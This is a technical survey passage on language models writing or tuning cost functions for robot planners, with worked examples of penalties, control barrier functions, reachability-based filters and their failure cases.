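To keep a recovery plan possible, the car travelling at 15 metres per second needs enough clear road to stop. It covers 30 metres during the two-second wait and about 19 more while braking at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs about 49 metres to wait at full speed. With only 40 metres, it must slow to about 13 metres per second at once. If the answer took 18 seconds, the car would need about 289 metres to wait at full speed.

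If stopping is dangerous, the software needs another safe manoeuvre. Going back to the last cost function that worked is quick, but it helps only if the new one was the problem. If the scene has changed, the old cost function is out of date too.

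## Limits on what the language model may write

Reverting to an old cost function helps only after the robot has acted on the new one. Designers can block some bad cost functions before then by restricting what the language model may write. The table lists the common restrictions, ordered roughly from least freedom to most.

| The language model may | Errors this excludes | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
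| Choose a preset cost | Faulty code, weights that nobody has tested | A preset that doesn't suit the scene, requests that no preset meets |
| Set weights within ranges | New terms, extreme values | Bad ratios between weights, values that are unsafe in a particular scene |
| Change weights by a capped amount | Sudden jumps | Gradual movement to bad weights, slow response to urgent requests |
| Fill in a reward template | Faulty formulas, nonexistent variables | Wrong targets, useful terms left switched off |
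| Write code with compulsory terms | Missing basics, such as a penalty on hard acceleration | Wrong signs or units in the other terms |
| Write any code | None | All of the above |

### Eleven settings on a racing car

The small racing car in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* is a one-tenth-scale vehicle whose onboard computer has 64 gigabytes of memory. The language model uses the graphics processor and the MPC planner uses the ordinary processor. The planner minimizes

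$$J = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\Big[q_n n_i^2 + q_v (v_i - v_{\text{ref}})^2 + q_\alpha \alpha_i^2 + q_a a_i^2 + q_\delta\,\Delta\delta_i^2\Big] + \text{final cost}$$

where $n$ is the sideways distance from the racing line, $v$ the speed, $\alpha$ the heading error, $a$ the acceleration and $\Delta\delta$ the change in steering angle. The final cost repeats the first three terms for the last predicted state. The planner must also respect limits on speed, acceleration and distance to the edges of the track. The language model can change eleven numbers:

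| Setting | Range | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on speed error | 0 to 2 | 10 |
| Weight on sideways error | 0 to 100 | 20 |
| Weight on heading error | 0 to 100 | 7 |
| Weight on acceleration | 0 to 1 | 0.01 |
| Weight on steering changes | 0 to 100 | 0.1 |
| Largest sideways acceleration | 0 to 20 | 10 |
| Lower limit on acceleration (braking) | −20 to 0 | −5 |
| Upper limit on acceleration | 0 to 20 | 5 |
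| Lowest speed | −2 to 5 | 1 |
| Highest speed | −1 to 10 | 5 |
| Track safety margin | 0 to 1.0 | 0.45 |

(The printed default for the speed weight lies outside its range, probably by mistake.) Only five of these settings are weights, and the other six change the planner's constraints. The researchers say the MPC planner ensures safety by satisfying its constraints. However, that protection depends on the limits the language model has set.

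Software selects the driving hints most similar to the instruction and adds them to the prompt. One hint is that the car can reverse only if the lowest speed is negative. Another is to keep the highest speed above the lowest. The ranges alone would allow a lowest speed of 5 and a highest speed of −1, which no motion satisfies. Only the second hint guards against this, although one line of ordinary code could rule it out.

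Limits can also contradict each other in less obvious ways. A published sample answer for reversing the car fixes the speed at −1 metre per second and sets an upper limit of −1 on a quantity called `dv`. If `dv` means acceleration, the car would have to hold a constant speed while accelerating backwards. The prompt forbids inventing names, but `dv` isn't in the list of settings, so the answer may come from a different version of the planner.

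The researchers tested four instructions in simulation. The table shows root-mean-square errors, an average that counts large errors more heavily. The middle column is for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, a small language model, given the list of settings but no hints. The last column is for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which was trained on 150 sample answers from GPT-4o, compressed to run on the car, and given hints.

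| Instruction and error measured | Default settings | Phi-3-mini, no hints | Qwen2.5, hints and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay far from the walls: distance from the centreline (m) | 0.7 | Did not finish | 0.43 |
| Drive at 1.25 m/s: speed error (m/s) | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Reverse at 1 m/s: speed error (m/s) | 4.6 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Drive less jerkily: acceleration (m/s²) | 1.5 | 11.8 | 1.5 |

The default settings didn't take the instructions into account, so large gains on speed and reversing are unsurprising. Qwen2.5 didn't make the car any smoother. Phi-3-mini, given the same list of ranges, made the acceleration almost eight times as large as the default settings did, so the ranges alone gave little protection. The researchers warn that the numbers depend on the map and vary between runs. On the physical car, Qwen2.5 kept the speed between 1.5 and 2.0 metres per second on request and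 moved the car away from a wall, but the researchers report no success rates.

### Values that are in range and unsafe

The track safety margin keeps the planned path away from the walls. When the car was stuck against a wall, the logged distance to that wall was about 0.147 metres, presumably measured from a point inside the car. If the margin is measured from the same point, the planner could plan a path that hits the wall whenever the margin is below 0.147 metres. The permitted range goes down to 0, and the sample answer for reversing set what appears to be the same margin to 0.1.

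Large values cause a different problem by leaving the car too little room. The track at the crash site was about 3.1 metres wide, so a margin of 1.0 metre on each side would leave a corridor of about 1.1 metres. The same margin would leave no permitted position on a track less than 2 metres wide. A range of 0.2 to 0.6 metres would avoid both problems here, but engineers would have to check it again for a wider car or a narrower track.

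The hint for a smooth ride creates a worse risk because it recommends setting both acceleration limits close to zero, and the lower limit determines how hard the car can brake. At 5 metres per second, the car stops in 2.5 metres with the default limit of −5 but needs 25 metres with a limit of −0.5. With a limit of 0, which the range also allows, the planner can't brake. Engineers could avoid this by letting the language model adjust only the weight on acceleration, so that hard braking is penalized more heavily but remains possible.

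### Why a range for each weight isn't enough

Suppose a robot follows a line and a person is standing on it. The robot passes at a distance $d$ to one side, and the planner minimizes

$$w_{\text{path}}\,d^2 + \frac{w_{\text{person}}}{d^2}$$

The first term keeps the robot near its line and the second keeps it away from the person. The cost is lowest at $d = (w_{\text{person}}/w_{\text{path}})^{1/4}$. If the language model may set each weight anywhere from 1 to 10, it can produce these distances:

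| $w_{\text{path}}$ | $w_{\text{person}}$ | Passing distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 m |
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 m |
| 10 | 1 | 0.56 m |
| 1 | 10 | 1.78 m |

All four pairs are within range, and the largest distance is more than three times the smallest. The software could also require $w_{\text{person}}$ to be at least as large as $w_{\text{path}}$, which would keep the robot at least 1 metre from a single person.

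That rule fails when two people stand 1.6 metres apart, one on each side of the line, and both weights are 1. The cost of passing between them is $2/0.8^2 \approx 3.1$, and the cost of going around them is at least 4.3, so the robot drives between them, 0.8 metres from each. A limit on the weights or their ratio that was tested with one person does not guarantee the same distance from two.

### Capped changes

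Another limit is how far a setting can move at once. *SRL-MPC* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example, though its navigation system has no language model. A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, adjusts three planner settings ten times a second for robots moving through a crowd.

| Setting | Range | Largest change per step | Time to cross the range |
|---|---|---|---|
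| Weight on following the path | 0.01 to 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 s |
| Weight on control effort | 0.1 to 10 | 0.5 | 2 s |
| Safety distance | 0.2 to 1.0 m | 0.1 m | 0.8 s |

The cap hardly restricts the path weight, which can cross its whole range in two steps. The ratio of the two weights can change even faster. If the path weight rises from 0.01 to 0.51 while the effort weight falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the ratio grows about 300-fold in a tenth of a second. Capping the percentage change would work better. If neither weight can change by more than 10 percent in one step, their ratio can grow by at most about 22 percent per step.

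Han and colleagues tested the system in simulated crowds of 25 robots with random shapes, over 100 episodes. An episode succeeded only if every robot reached its goal. The researchers compared the system with fixed settings and with a simple rule that switched to a second preset whenever a robot had been nearly stationary for one second.

| Method | All robots arrived | Collision | Time ran out |
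|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings | 68% | 13% | 19% |
| Rule with two presets | 75% | 2% | 23% |
| Network with ranges and caps | 92% | 6% | 2% |

The presets led to few collisions but often left robots stuck. The network was much better at getting robots to their goals, but it still had collisions in 6 percent of episodes, even with every setting in range and every change capped. The planner treats the safety distance as a soft penalty, so the settings can't guarantee that robots stay apart.

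With 15 robots, all 100 episodes succeeded when new settings took effect half a second late, but delaying the motion commands by 0.3 seconds reduced the success rate to 2 percent. This supports letting a slower component choose the settings, though most language models take longer than half a second.

The cap must also suit the speed of the language model. If the model answered every 5.5 seconds and could change the effort weight by only 0.5 each time, it would need 20 answers, or almost two minutes, to cross the range. It is more practical for the model to choose a target value and for software to move the setting towards it at a limited rate.

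### Code with compulsory terms

Reward templates avoid bad weight ratios but restrict the robot to terms that engineers have provided. Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues (2024), in *Hey Robot! Personalizing Robot Navigation through Model Predictive Control*, gave the language model more freedom while keeping a few terms compulsory. GPT-4o-mini wrote cost functions for a wheeled robot that moves among people. A typed request goes through these steps:

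1. GPT-4o-mini reads the request and the current cost code. It decides whether new weights are enough or the task needs a new cost. If the user asks the robot to adapt to its surroundings, GPT-4o-mini first describes a camera image.
2. For a new cost, it writes the code. The code must penalize acceleration, turning speed and any difference from a reference speed. GPT-4o-mini can add ready-made terms, such as distance to a goal, or write its own.
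3. Software rebuilds the MPC solver with the new cost and reloads it while the robot is in use.
4. GPT-4o-mini rates each term from 0 to 10 and the software divides by the mean rating, as in the later driving planner but without hand-tuned weights. GPT-4o-mini sets physical quantities, such as the reference speed, directly.

Changing only the weights in the cost function takes about 3 seconds, and writing a new cost function takes about 7. The constraints against hitting people and obstacles are separate from the cost function, and GPT-4o-mini can't change them.

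The compulsory terms give every cost a target speed and penalties on abrupt movement, but a rating of 0 would switch any of them off.

Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues tried six requests for new costs ten times each, and 58 of the 60 results were correct. In one failure, the request was to maximize the distance to the nearest person, but the code minimized it. In the other, GPT-4o-mini wrote the safe distance into the code as a fixed number, so later requests couldn't adjust it.

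As printed, the formula for keeping a safe distance contains two such errors. It compares the squared distance to a person with the safe distance itself, so a setting of 1.5 metres would act like 1.22 metres. It also applies only when the robot is farther away than that, so it would pull the robot back towards the person. The robot kept its distance in tests, so the errors are probably only in the paper, but code containing them would run without an error message.

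Setting weights also succeeded in 58 of 60 trials. Both failures came from the request "Be smoother". GPT-4o-mini raised the ratings for smoothness but raised those for following the path even more. Suppose five terms all start at 5, and the new ratings are 9 and 9 for the path, 7 and 7 for smoothness, and 5 for speed. Dividing each rating by the mean, which is now 7.4, lowers the smoothness weights from 1 to 0.95. Software could catch this by checking that the weights a request was meant to raise have risen.

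The researchers then simulated the whole system in a corridor with pedestrians, ten times for each instruction. The robot always had to follow a path, with or without an added instruction.

| Added instruction | Duration | Average speed | Closest distance to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 s | 2.49 m/s | 0.22 m |
| Drive quickly | 13.7 s | 2.56 m/s | 0.19 m |
| Drive carefully | 24.1 s | 1.38 m/s | 0.15 m |
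| Factory without humans | 13.8 s | 2.55 m/s | 0.33 m |
| Hospital | 23.6 s | 1.41 m/s | 0.25 m |
| Keep at least 1.5 m from pedestrians | 19.8 s | 1.74 m/s | 1.16 m |

The robot had no collisions in 60 runs, a good result for the separate constraints. But when told to drive carefully, it drove slowly and passed closer to people than it did without any instruction. Driving slowly is only part of what most people would mean by careful. The request for 1.5 metres had a strong effect, but the robot still came within 1.16 metres on average, because the distance was a term in the cost and the planner could trade it against the other terms.

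In a laboratory test, a user gave a small Turtlebot robot a series of new instructions while it drove among four pedestrians. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues report that the robot followed the instructions successfully. They published a video of the test but no measurements, and they leave trials with different users to future work.

### Checks before a cost takes effect

Code with fewer restrictions needs more checking. In CoRAL, Cicek and colleagues pass the whole simulated environment to the generated function, so a faulty line could change the simulation as well as read from it.

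Software can safely run the code on a few sample states in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to the motors, files or network. The test should pass the function a read-only copy of the state, check that every result is a finite number, and time the function. CoRAL's planner evaluates the cost 8,192 times per cycle, once for each step of each rollout. A function that takes 0.1 milliseconds would use 0.8 seconds of processor time per cycle, but the planner has only 0.1 seconds per cycle, so it would have to split the work across its processor cores.

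Software can also test a term's direction by comparing its values in sample states. If the request is to stay away from people, a robot 2 metres from a person should have a lower cost than one at 1 metre. This test would have caught the code that minimized the distance. Engineers can write these tests in advance for common quantities like speed and distance, but not for every term a language model might invent.

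The next step is to test the cost in simulation and judge the result by something other than the cost, such as collisions or closest distance. A few runs are likely to catch only frequent failures. If a cost leads to a collision in 6 percent of episodes, the chance of seeing at least one collision is 6 percent in one run, 71 percent in 20 runs and 95 percent in 50 runs. If each run took 14 seconds and the simulation ran in real time on one computer, 50 runs would take almost 12 minutes. That is fast enough for preparing presets overnight but too slow for a request typed while the robot is moving.

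### What a person can approve

In the later driving planner by Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, the summary that the passenger approves has no numbers, so the passenger can use it to spot a misunderstood request but not to judge how large the change is. When passengers said they were late, the summaries described the change as driving faster or "as quickly as possible". The reference speeds were equivalent to 54 and 72 kilometres per hour. A passenger who would accept the first speed but not the second can't tell from the summary which one the planner will use, or whether it is above the speed limit.

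The summary also can't reveal a mismatch between the code and the intended behavior, because the same language model writes both the summary and the code. A summary of the code that minimized the distance to people would probably have described the robot as keeping away from them, so approving it would have given the user false confidence.

A more useful summary would include measurements from a simulated run, which ordinary software can calculate. For example, it could show the passenger that the target speed will rise from 36 to 72 kilometres per hour and that the car will leave 8 metres to the vehicle ahead. For a smoother ride on the racing car, it could show that the stopping distance has grown from 2.5 to 25 metres. Most people can judge a speed or a distance, but few could judge a ratio of 25 between the risk and speed weights. The measurements describe only the simulated scene, so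 a passenger who approves them still knows little about how the car will behave in a different one.

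## Constraints and safety filters outside the cost

A passenger who approves a simulated stopping distance has no assurance that the car will keep that distance on the next road. One way to provide that assurance is to have the language model write the cost, which determines what the robot tries to do, while engineers limit what the robot may do, using separate software that the model can't change. Du and Chan find the same split across recent research, with a safety filter that checks every language model output before the robot acts on it. But they also let the language model adjust constraint sets, so it could loosen them, as it could on the small racing car.

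Stating a limit in the prompt is a poor substitute for enforcing it with a constraint or safety filter. In *SafeHarness* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote code to control a simulated arm in 32 household tasks, each with an obstacle that the prompt told it not to touch. With a library of ready-made skills, Astra left the obstacle undisturbed in only 34.4 percent of 320 episodes, even though it mentioned the obstacle in its written reasoning.

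Xu and colleagues then added software that rejected any route passing within 12 centimetres of the obstacle and chose grasps on the side away from it. The rate rose to 91.9 percent, and task success rose from 50.0 to 81.2 percent. The software checked routes against approximate boxes around the objects, so it didn't guarantee safety either.

### Why a large penalty is not a constraint

Engineers often try to express a limit as a very large penalty in the cost. In MPPI, this fails when every sampled rollout breaks the limit. If each rollout receives the same penalty $M$, its weight becomes

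$$\frac{\exp\left(-\frac{1}{\lambda}(S_k+M)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\lambda}(S_j+M)\right)} = \frac{e^{-M/\lambda}\,\exp\left(-\frac{1}{\lambda}S_k\right)}{e^{-M/\lambda}\sum_j \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\lambda}S_j\right)} = w_k$$

The factor $e^{-M/\lambda}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the weights are the same as without the penalty. In the earlier example, three rollouts had costs of 1, 2 and 4, and the robot moved at 0.60 metres per second. If all three hit a wall and the penalty adds a million to each cost, the robot's speed doesn't change. The penalty works as intended if only the fastest rollout hits the wall. That rollout's weight drops to zero, the other two get 0.88 and 0.12, and the robot slows to about 0.36 metres per second.

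Predictive sampling has the same weakness, since it picks the lowest-cost rollout even if all of them collide. An infinite penalty doesn't help, because if every rollout collides, every exponential is zero and the formula divides zero by zero.

A graded penalty, which grows with the number of steps in collision, doesn't cancel completely. It favours rollouts that collide later or more briefly, but the robot still follows a plan that collides. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues' driving planner applies its heavy penalty on collision risk at each step, so the penalty would cancel only if every rollout crossed the threshold equally often. They published nothing showing that cancellation caused the crash on the ramp.

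The case where every rollout breaks a limit is most likely in tight spaces. If 1 in 100 random rollouts is safe, a planner that draws 256 independent samples finds no safe one in about 8 percent of its cycles. Borquez, Raus and colleagues (2025) give an example in *DualGuard MPPI* with a small remote-controlled car. Near a sharp corner, every path that ordinary MPPI sampled left the track, and the car left it too. This shows that the problem occurs on real hardware, but not how much of the failure came from cancellation.

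*C-Free-Uniform* (2025) points out that a penalty only changes the scores of trajectories the planner has already sampled, so a larger penalty doesn't make a safe sample more likely.

In *BC-MPPI* (2025), MPPI with penalties alone failed to reach its target in every test, and collisions increased rapidly with the number of obstacles. This is weak evidence against penalties in general, because MPPI with penalties reaches its goals in other studies. Its failure here even among stationary obstacles suggests that the researchers could have tuned it better.

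According to *SIT-LMPC* (2026), very large fixed penalties can make a robot overcautious, so its planner recalculates the penalties as the robot moves. *COSMIK-MPPI* (2026) drops the added penalty and instead reduces the credit a rollout earns after it comes too close to a person. Both changes make the planner less likely to choose unsafe plans, but neither alone rules them out.

### Three ways to enforce a limit

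All three methods start from a function $h(x)$ that is positive when the robot is inside its limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a robot that must stay at least 0.2 metres from a wall, $h$ is its distance to the wall minus 0.2.

**State constraints** build the limit into the planning problem:

$$\min_{u}\ \sum_{t=0}^{T} c(x_t,u_t) \quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x_t)\ge 0 \ \text{ for every } t$$

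The solver may choose only plans that satisfy the condition, and the cost ranks those plans. No weight in $c$, however large, can make the solver choose an excluded plan.

However, the condition covers only the planner's horizon. Suppose the car from the earlier braking example, which needs 18.75 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, is driving towards a wall at that speed and plans one second ahead. When the wall is 18 metres away, a plan to keep driving at the same speed satisfies the constraint because the car travels only 15 metres in that second, but the car can no longer stop before the wall.

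**Control barrier functions** limit how fast the robot may approach the boundary. The condition is

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a gain. If the robot is 0.5 metres from the wall, then $h = 0.3$. With a gain of 1 per second, $h$ may fall by at most 0.3 metres per second, so the robot may approach at no more than 0.3 metres per second. At 0.3 metres from the wall, the limit is 0.1 metres per second. The robot slows as it gets closer and never quite reaches the 0.2-metre boundary.

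A safety filter applies this condition after the planner has finished, by solving a small optimization problem to find the permitted action closest to the planned one. If the planned velocity is 0.8 metres per second towards the wall and 0.5 along it, the filter cuts the approach to 0.3 and leaves the sideways motion unchanged. Even if the language model multiplied the weight on speed by a thousand, the filter would still limit the approach to 0.3 metres per second.

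**Reachability analysis** works out in advance from which states the robot can still stay safe. Its value function is

$$V(x) = \max_{u}\ \min_{t}\ h(x_t)$$

This is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it does its best to stay safe from now on. For the car, $h$ is the distance to the wall and the best action is full braking, so $V$ is the current distance minus the 18.75 metres the car needs to stop from its current speed. At 30 metres, $V$ is 11.25. At 18 metres, it is −0.75, so a collision is unavoidable.

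A simple filter leaves the planner's action unchanged while $V$ is positive and replaces it with the safest action when $V$ reaches zero. Borquez and colleagues apply this filter twice. They first filter each step of each MPPI rollout, so every rollout is safe according to the model and the cost needs no collision penalty. They then filter the averaged plan, because averaging safe rollouts can still steer the robot into an obstacle.

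### Reachability for costs written by a language model

Wang, Jordana and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems*, combined state constraints with reachability for exactly this kind of robot. In their design, a language model turns a person's request into a cost function, and an MPC planner minimizes it subject to limits set beforehand. They add one condition to the planning problem:

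$$V(x_T) \ge 0$$

The plan must end in a state from which the robot can stay safe indefinitely. For the car, this rule already excludes driving on for a second when the wall is 30 metres away, because the car would end 15 metres from the wall at full speed, where $V$ is −3.75. It therefore has to start braking within the second.

Wang, Jordana and colleagues prove that if the robot starts in a state with $V \ge 0$, an allowed plan exists in every later cycle, because applying the first part of an allowed plan takes the robot to another state from which it can stay safe. The proof assumes that nothing disturbs the robot.

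They also claim that the robot won't violate the preset limits even if the language model makes things up or someone attacks it with hostile instructions. The reasoning is sound within the mathematical model, because the cost is only minimized and doesn't affect which plans are allowed. But the proof shows only that an allowed plan exists, and a derivative-based solver may fail to find one in time when the cost has jumps. An attacker can also use the cost to command anything that the limits don't forbid.

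The experiments used hand-written distances to a goal as costs, so they didn't test the claim about language models. In the first experiment, a simulated car had to reach its goal among obstacles within two seconds. The comparison planner had the same obstacle constraints but lacked the condition on the final state.

| Planning horizon | With the final condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 100% | 80% |
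| 0.2 seconds | 100% | 90% |
| 0.4 seconds | 99% | 98% |

The condition matters most when the planning horizon is short. The one failure at 0.4 seconds shouldn't have happened according to the proof, so it presumably came from something the proof leaves out, such as the approximation of $V$ or the solver.

For the car, the software computed $V$ on a grid of 3.75 million points. The second experiment used an arm with six joints to carry a cup of coffee. The arm's state has 12 numbers, and a grid with 50 points for each number would have about $2 \times 10^{20}$ points, so the researchers used a learned approximation of $V$ instead. The arm succeeded in 11 of 15 trials, compared with 3 of 15 without the final condition, but Wang, Jordana and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no formal guarantee when $V$ is learned.

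### A safety layer that checks the plan

Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, placed the check after the language model's output. In their system, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes short sequences of speeds and turning rates directly, without a cost. The safety layer works as follows:

1. It calculates a region that is certain to contain every position the robot could reach under the plan, given noise. It uses recorded motion data, so nobody has to write a model of the robot.
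2. If any of these regions overlaps an obstacle, the layer adjusts the actions step by step to move the regions away.
3. If it finds no safe version in time, the robot uses the previous safe plan, which ends in a stop.

The theorem guarantees that a robot that starts safe stays safe, whatever plans the language model writes, as long as the safety layer checks each one. The proof is by induction. At the start, the robot can brake and stand still. At each later step, either the new plan passes the check or the robot still has its previous safe plan.

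The theorem assumes that the obstacles stand still, the robot senses them all instantly, noise stays within known bounds and the recorded data are extensive enough. The paper's conclusion refers to "dynamic and unpredictable environments", but a person walking across the room violates the first assumption. Stopping is then not always safe, because the person can walk into the robot.

Hafez and colleagues report that a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, had no collisions in two environments. A real JetRacer, a small car, also reached its target among boxes while ten motion-capture cameras tracked its position. They don't say how many runs they made. They also found that GPT-4o tended to answer with a speed of zero, so the prompt required at least 0.1 metres per second. This meant that only the safety layer was allowed to stop the robot.

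The layer checks only actions, so it could check an MPPI plan made with a language model's cost in the same way, but its speed would be a limitation. One check took 0.04 seconds for a three-step plan among three obstacles and 0.22 seconds for a ten-step plan among five. CoRAL's planner has 0.1 seconds for a 32-step plan.

### When the language model writes the barrier

Engineers can't foresee every situation a safety limit must cover, so *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to set the limit for a simulated car on roads with unknown friction. In the main experiments, the model chose how far the car could stray from the centre of the lane (3, 5 or 10 metres) and made an initial guess about the friction. In an additional experiment, it wrote the function $h$ itself.

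Letting a language model write an ordinary control barrier function is risky because two functions with the same boundary can allow different speeds. Replacing $h$ with $h^3$ in the wall example keeps the boundary at 0.2 metres but reduces the permitted approach speed at 0.5 metres from 0.3 to 0.1 metres per second.

Wang, Deng and colleagues avoid this by using only the sign of $h$. Their software estimates the probability $\Psi$ that the car will stay within the limit over a longer period, given its current estimate of the friction. It then restricts each action so that $\Psi$ can't fall too fast towards a chosen threshold, such as 90 percent. This restriction has the same form as the barrier condition, with $\Psi$ minus the threshold in place of $h$. They prove that if $\Psi$ starts above the threshold and every action satisfies the restriction, the expected value of $\Psi$ stays at or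 above the threshold.

The result is a statement about an average. If half of all drives had a 100 percent chance of staying in the lane and the other half had 80 percent, the average would still be 90. It also depends on several things that the proof takes as given:

- the function $h$ marks the right boundary
- the software's belief about friction matches its real uncertainty
- the estimate of $\Psi$ is accurate (one test used 100 simulated futures per estimate)
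- some permitted action exists at every step

The language model can break only the first condition. The prompt specified a function of the lane error $e$ that is at least zero at the centre and at most zero at the limit on either side. The table gives the values of the four published examples, with a limit of 3 metres, at 1.5 metres from the centre, where the car should count as safe.

| Function | Value at 1.5 m | Counts as safe |
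|---|---|---|
| $\exp(-\lvert e\rvert/3) - 1$ | −0.39 | No |
| $(9-e^2)/(9+e^2)$ | 0.60 | Yes |
| $\exp(-e^2/9) - 1/\mathrm{e}$ | 0.41 | Yes |
| $1-(\lvert e\rvert/3)^3$ | 0.88 | Yes |

The first function is zero on the centre line and negative everywhere else, so it classifies a car one centimetre off centre as unsafe, yet it passes all three checks in the prompt. Wang, Deng and colleagues report identical driving with all four functions, so the formula is probably a misprint of one that subtracts $1/\mathrm{e}$, where $\mathrm{e}$ is the base of natural logarithms, instead of 1. Still, it shows that checking three points isn't enough to verify a boundary. Software could instantly evaluate the function at a few hundred points across the road.

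In *BarrierBench* (2025), a language model proposes barrier functions, a separate program tries to verify them, and the results go back to the model for another attempt. The method succeeded for 90 percent of 100 test systems. The verification covers the mathematics of the barrier, but a person still has to specify the states the system should avoid.

The language model's choice of lane limit is a bigger concern. A lane is typically about 3.5 metres wide, so a car 10 metres off centre has left it. The test instructions included requests to "Allow wider lane deviation for faster maneuvers" and to reduce the safety margin. When the model loosens a limit in response, the guarantee holds only for the looser limit. The model has then changed the constraints, which keeping them separate from the cost was meant to prevent.

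In simulation, when people wrongly described an icy road as dry, the method kept the car within 3 metres of the centre 94 to 100 percent of the time on the first drive, depending on the language model. A comparison planner that also adapted to the friction did so 23 to 78 percent of the time. In a broader test without a language model, the researchers classed only 37 of 108 combinations of settings as feasible. In the other 71, every method had less than a 30 percent chance of staying within the limit.

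### Where the guarantees fail

A filter uses measured positions. If a camera overestimates the distance to the wall by 0.25 metres, the robot touches the wall when the measured distance is 0.25 metres and $h$ is still positive. Engineers can add the largest expected error to the minimum distance, but that error is hard to estimate when a tracker can lose an object altogether, as CoRAL's did.

Errors in the dynamics model are most dangerous for a filter that intervenes only at the last moment. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared instead of 6. A reachability filter computed for a dry road starts braking 18.75 metres from the wall, and the car hits the wall at about 10.6 metres per second. The calculation can allow for this by assuming the worst disturbance within a stated bound, as Borquez and colleagues do, but the car then brakes earlier on dry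 roads too.

Simplified models cause similar errors. *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral* (2026) reports that the value function could be computed only for a reduced model of the robot, because the full model required too much computation. The resulting safe region contained errors, so filtering every MPPI rollout with it no longer kept the full system safe.

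Barrier functions can also require harder braking than a robot can deliver. The wall example assumes that the robot can reach any commanded speed instantly. With a gain of 10 per second, it could approach at 3 metres per second from 0.5 metres away and would then have to brake at 30 metres per second squared, about three times gravity. The gain therefore has to be low enough for the motors to provide the required braking.

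There may be no permitted action when two people approach the robot from opposite sides or an obstacle appears inside the stopping distance. The way engineers state the limit can also cause this. For the simulated car, an ordinary barrier on lane error made the problem infeasible. The controller sets how fast the steering angle changes, but how fast the lane error changes depends on the car's current speed and heading, so no command can affect the condition immediately.

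The software needs a rule for such cases. It can brake, reuse the last safe plan or relax the constraint, but relaxing the constraint turns it back into a penalty.

A filter can also leave a robot stuck. If the cost is the straight-line distance to a goal behind the wall, the planner keeps commanding full speed ahead, and the filter holds the robot just over 0.2 metres from the wall, where it is safe but never reaches the goal.

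In Xu and colleagues' experiments, placing a barrier filter called AEGIS after the learned policy π0.5 raised the share of episodes without a disturbed obstacle from 17.1 to 68.9 percent and task success from 57.8 to 67.5 percent. On the group of tasks with two subgoals, however, success fell from 54.3 to 46.3 percent. They explain that the filter can block a motion but can't provide a better one, and that the harm from each interruption adds up.

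Putting the constraint inside the planner helps because the planner can then compare permitted ways around the obstacle, but it doesn't fix a planning horizon that is too short.

The most basic gap is harm that no constraint describes. A geometric filter lets a robot carry a full cup of water over a laptop because nothing collides. Wang, Jordana and colleagues limited the arm's joint accelerations so that it wouldn't spill coffee, but only because they had thought of spilling. A robot asked to hold hot coffee above someone's lap could do so within every limit in their experiment.

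Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, used a language model to fill some of this gap. They used it to determine, for each object in the scene, where the held object must not go, whether the robot should approach with caution and whether it must keep the held object level. When the robot holds a cup of water near a laptop, it must keep the cup level, approach with caution and avoid the space above the laptop. A dry sponge may still pass over the laptop. Software extends the laptop's shape upwards to form a forbidden region and applies a barrier function to it. Caution lowers the gain, and halving the gain in the wall example would halve the permitted approach speed to 0.15 metres per second.

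In this system, the language model can add limits to the ordinary collision constraints but can't remove any. A mistaken addition may block a harmless motion or leave the robot no path, but it doesn't permit a collision. An omission is more serious, because the guarantee covers only the hazards on the model's list. That list depends on the vision system's labels, which come from a fixed set of categories, so a mislabelled object gets the wrong limits.

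Some hazards are hard to express as a region in space. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) has a model compare pairs of camera images and judge which is less safe under a constraint written in words. The prompt includes indirect harm, such as a held object knocking over something fragile. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) examines the request and accepts, rejects or defers it before a language model writes any plan or code. Such a gate could refuse the request about the coffee, but it decides before the robot moves, and someone may sit down under the cup afterwards.
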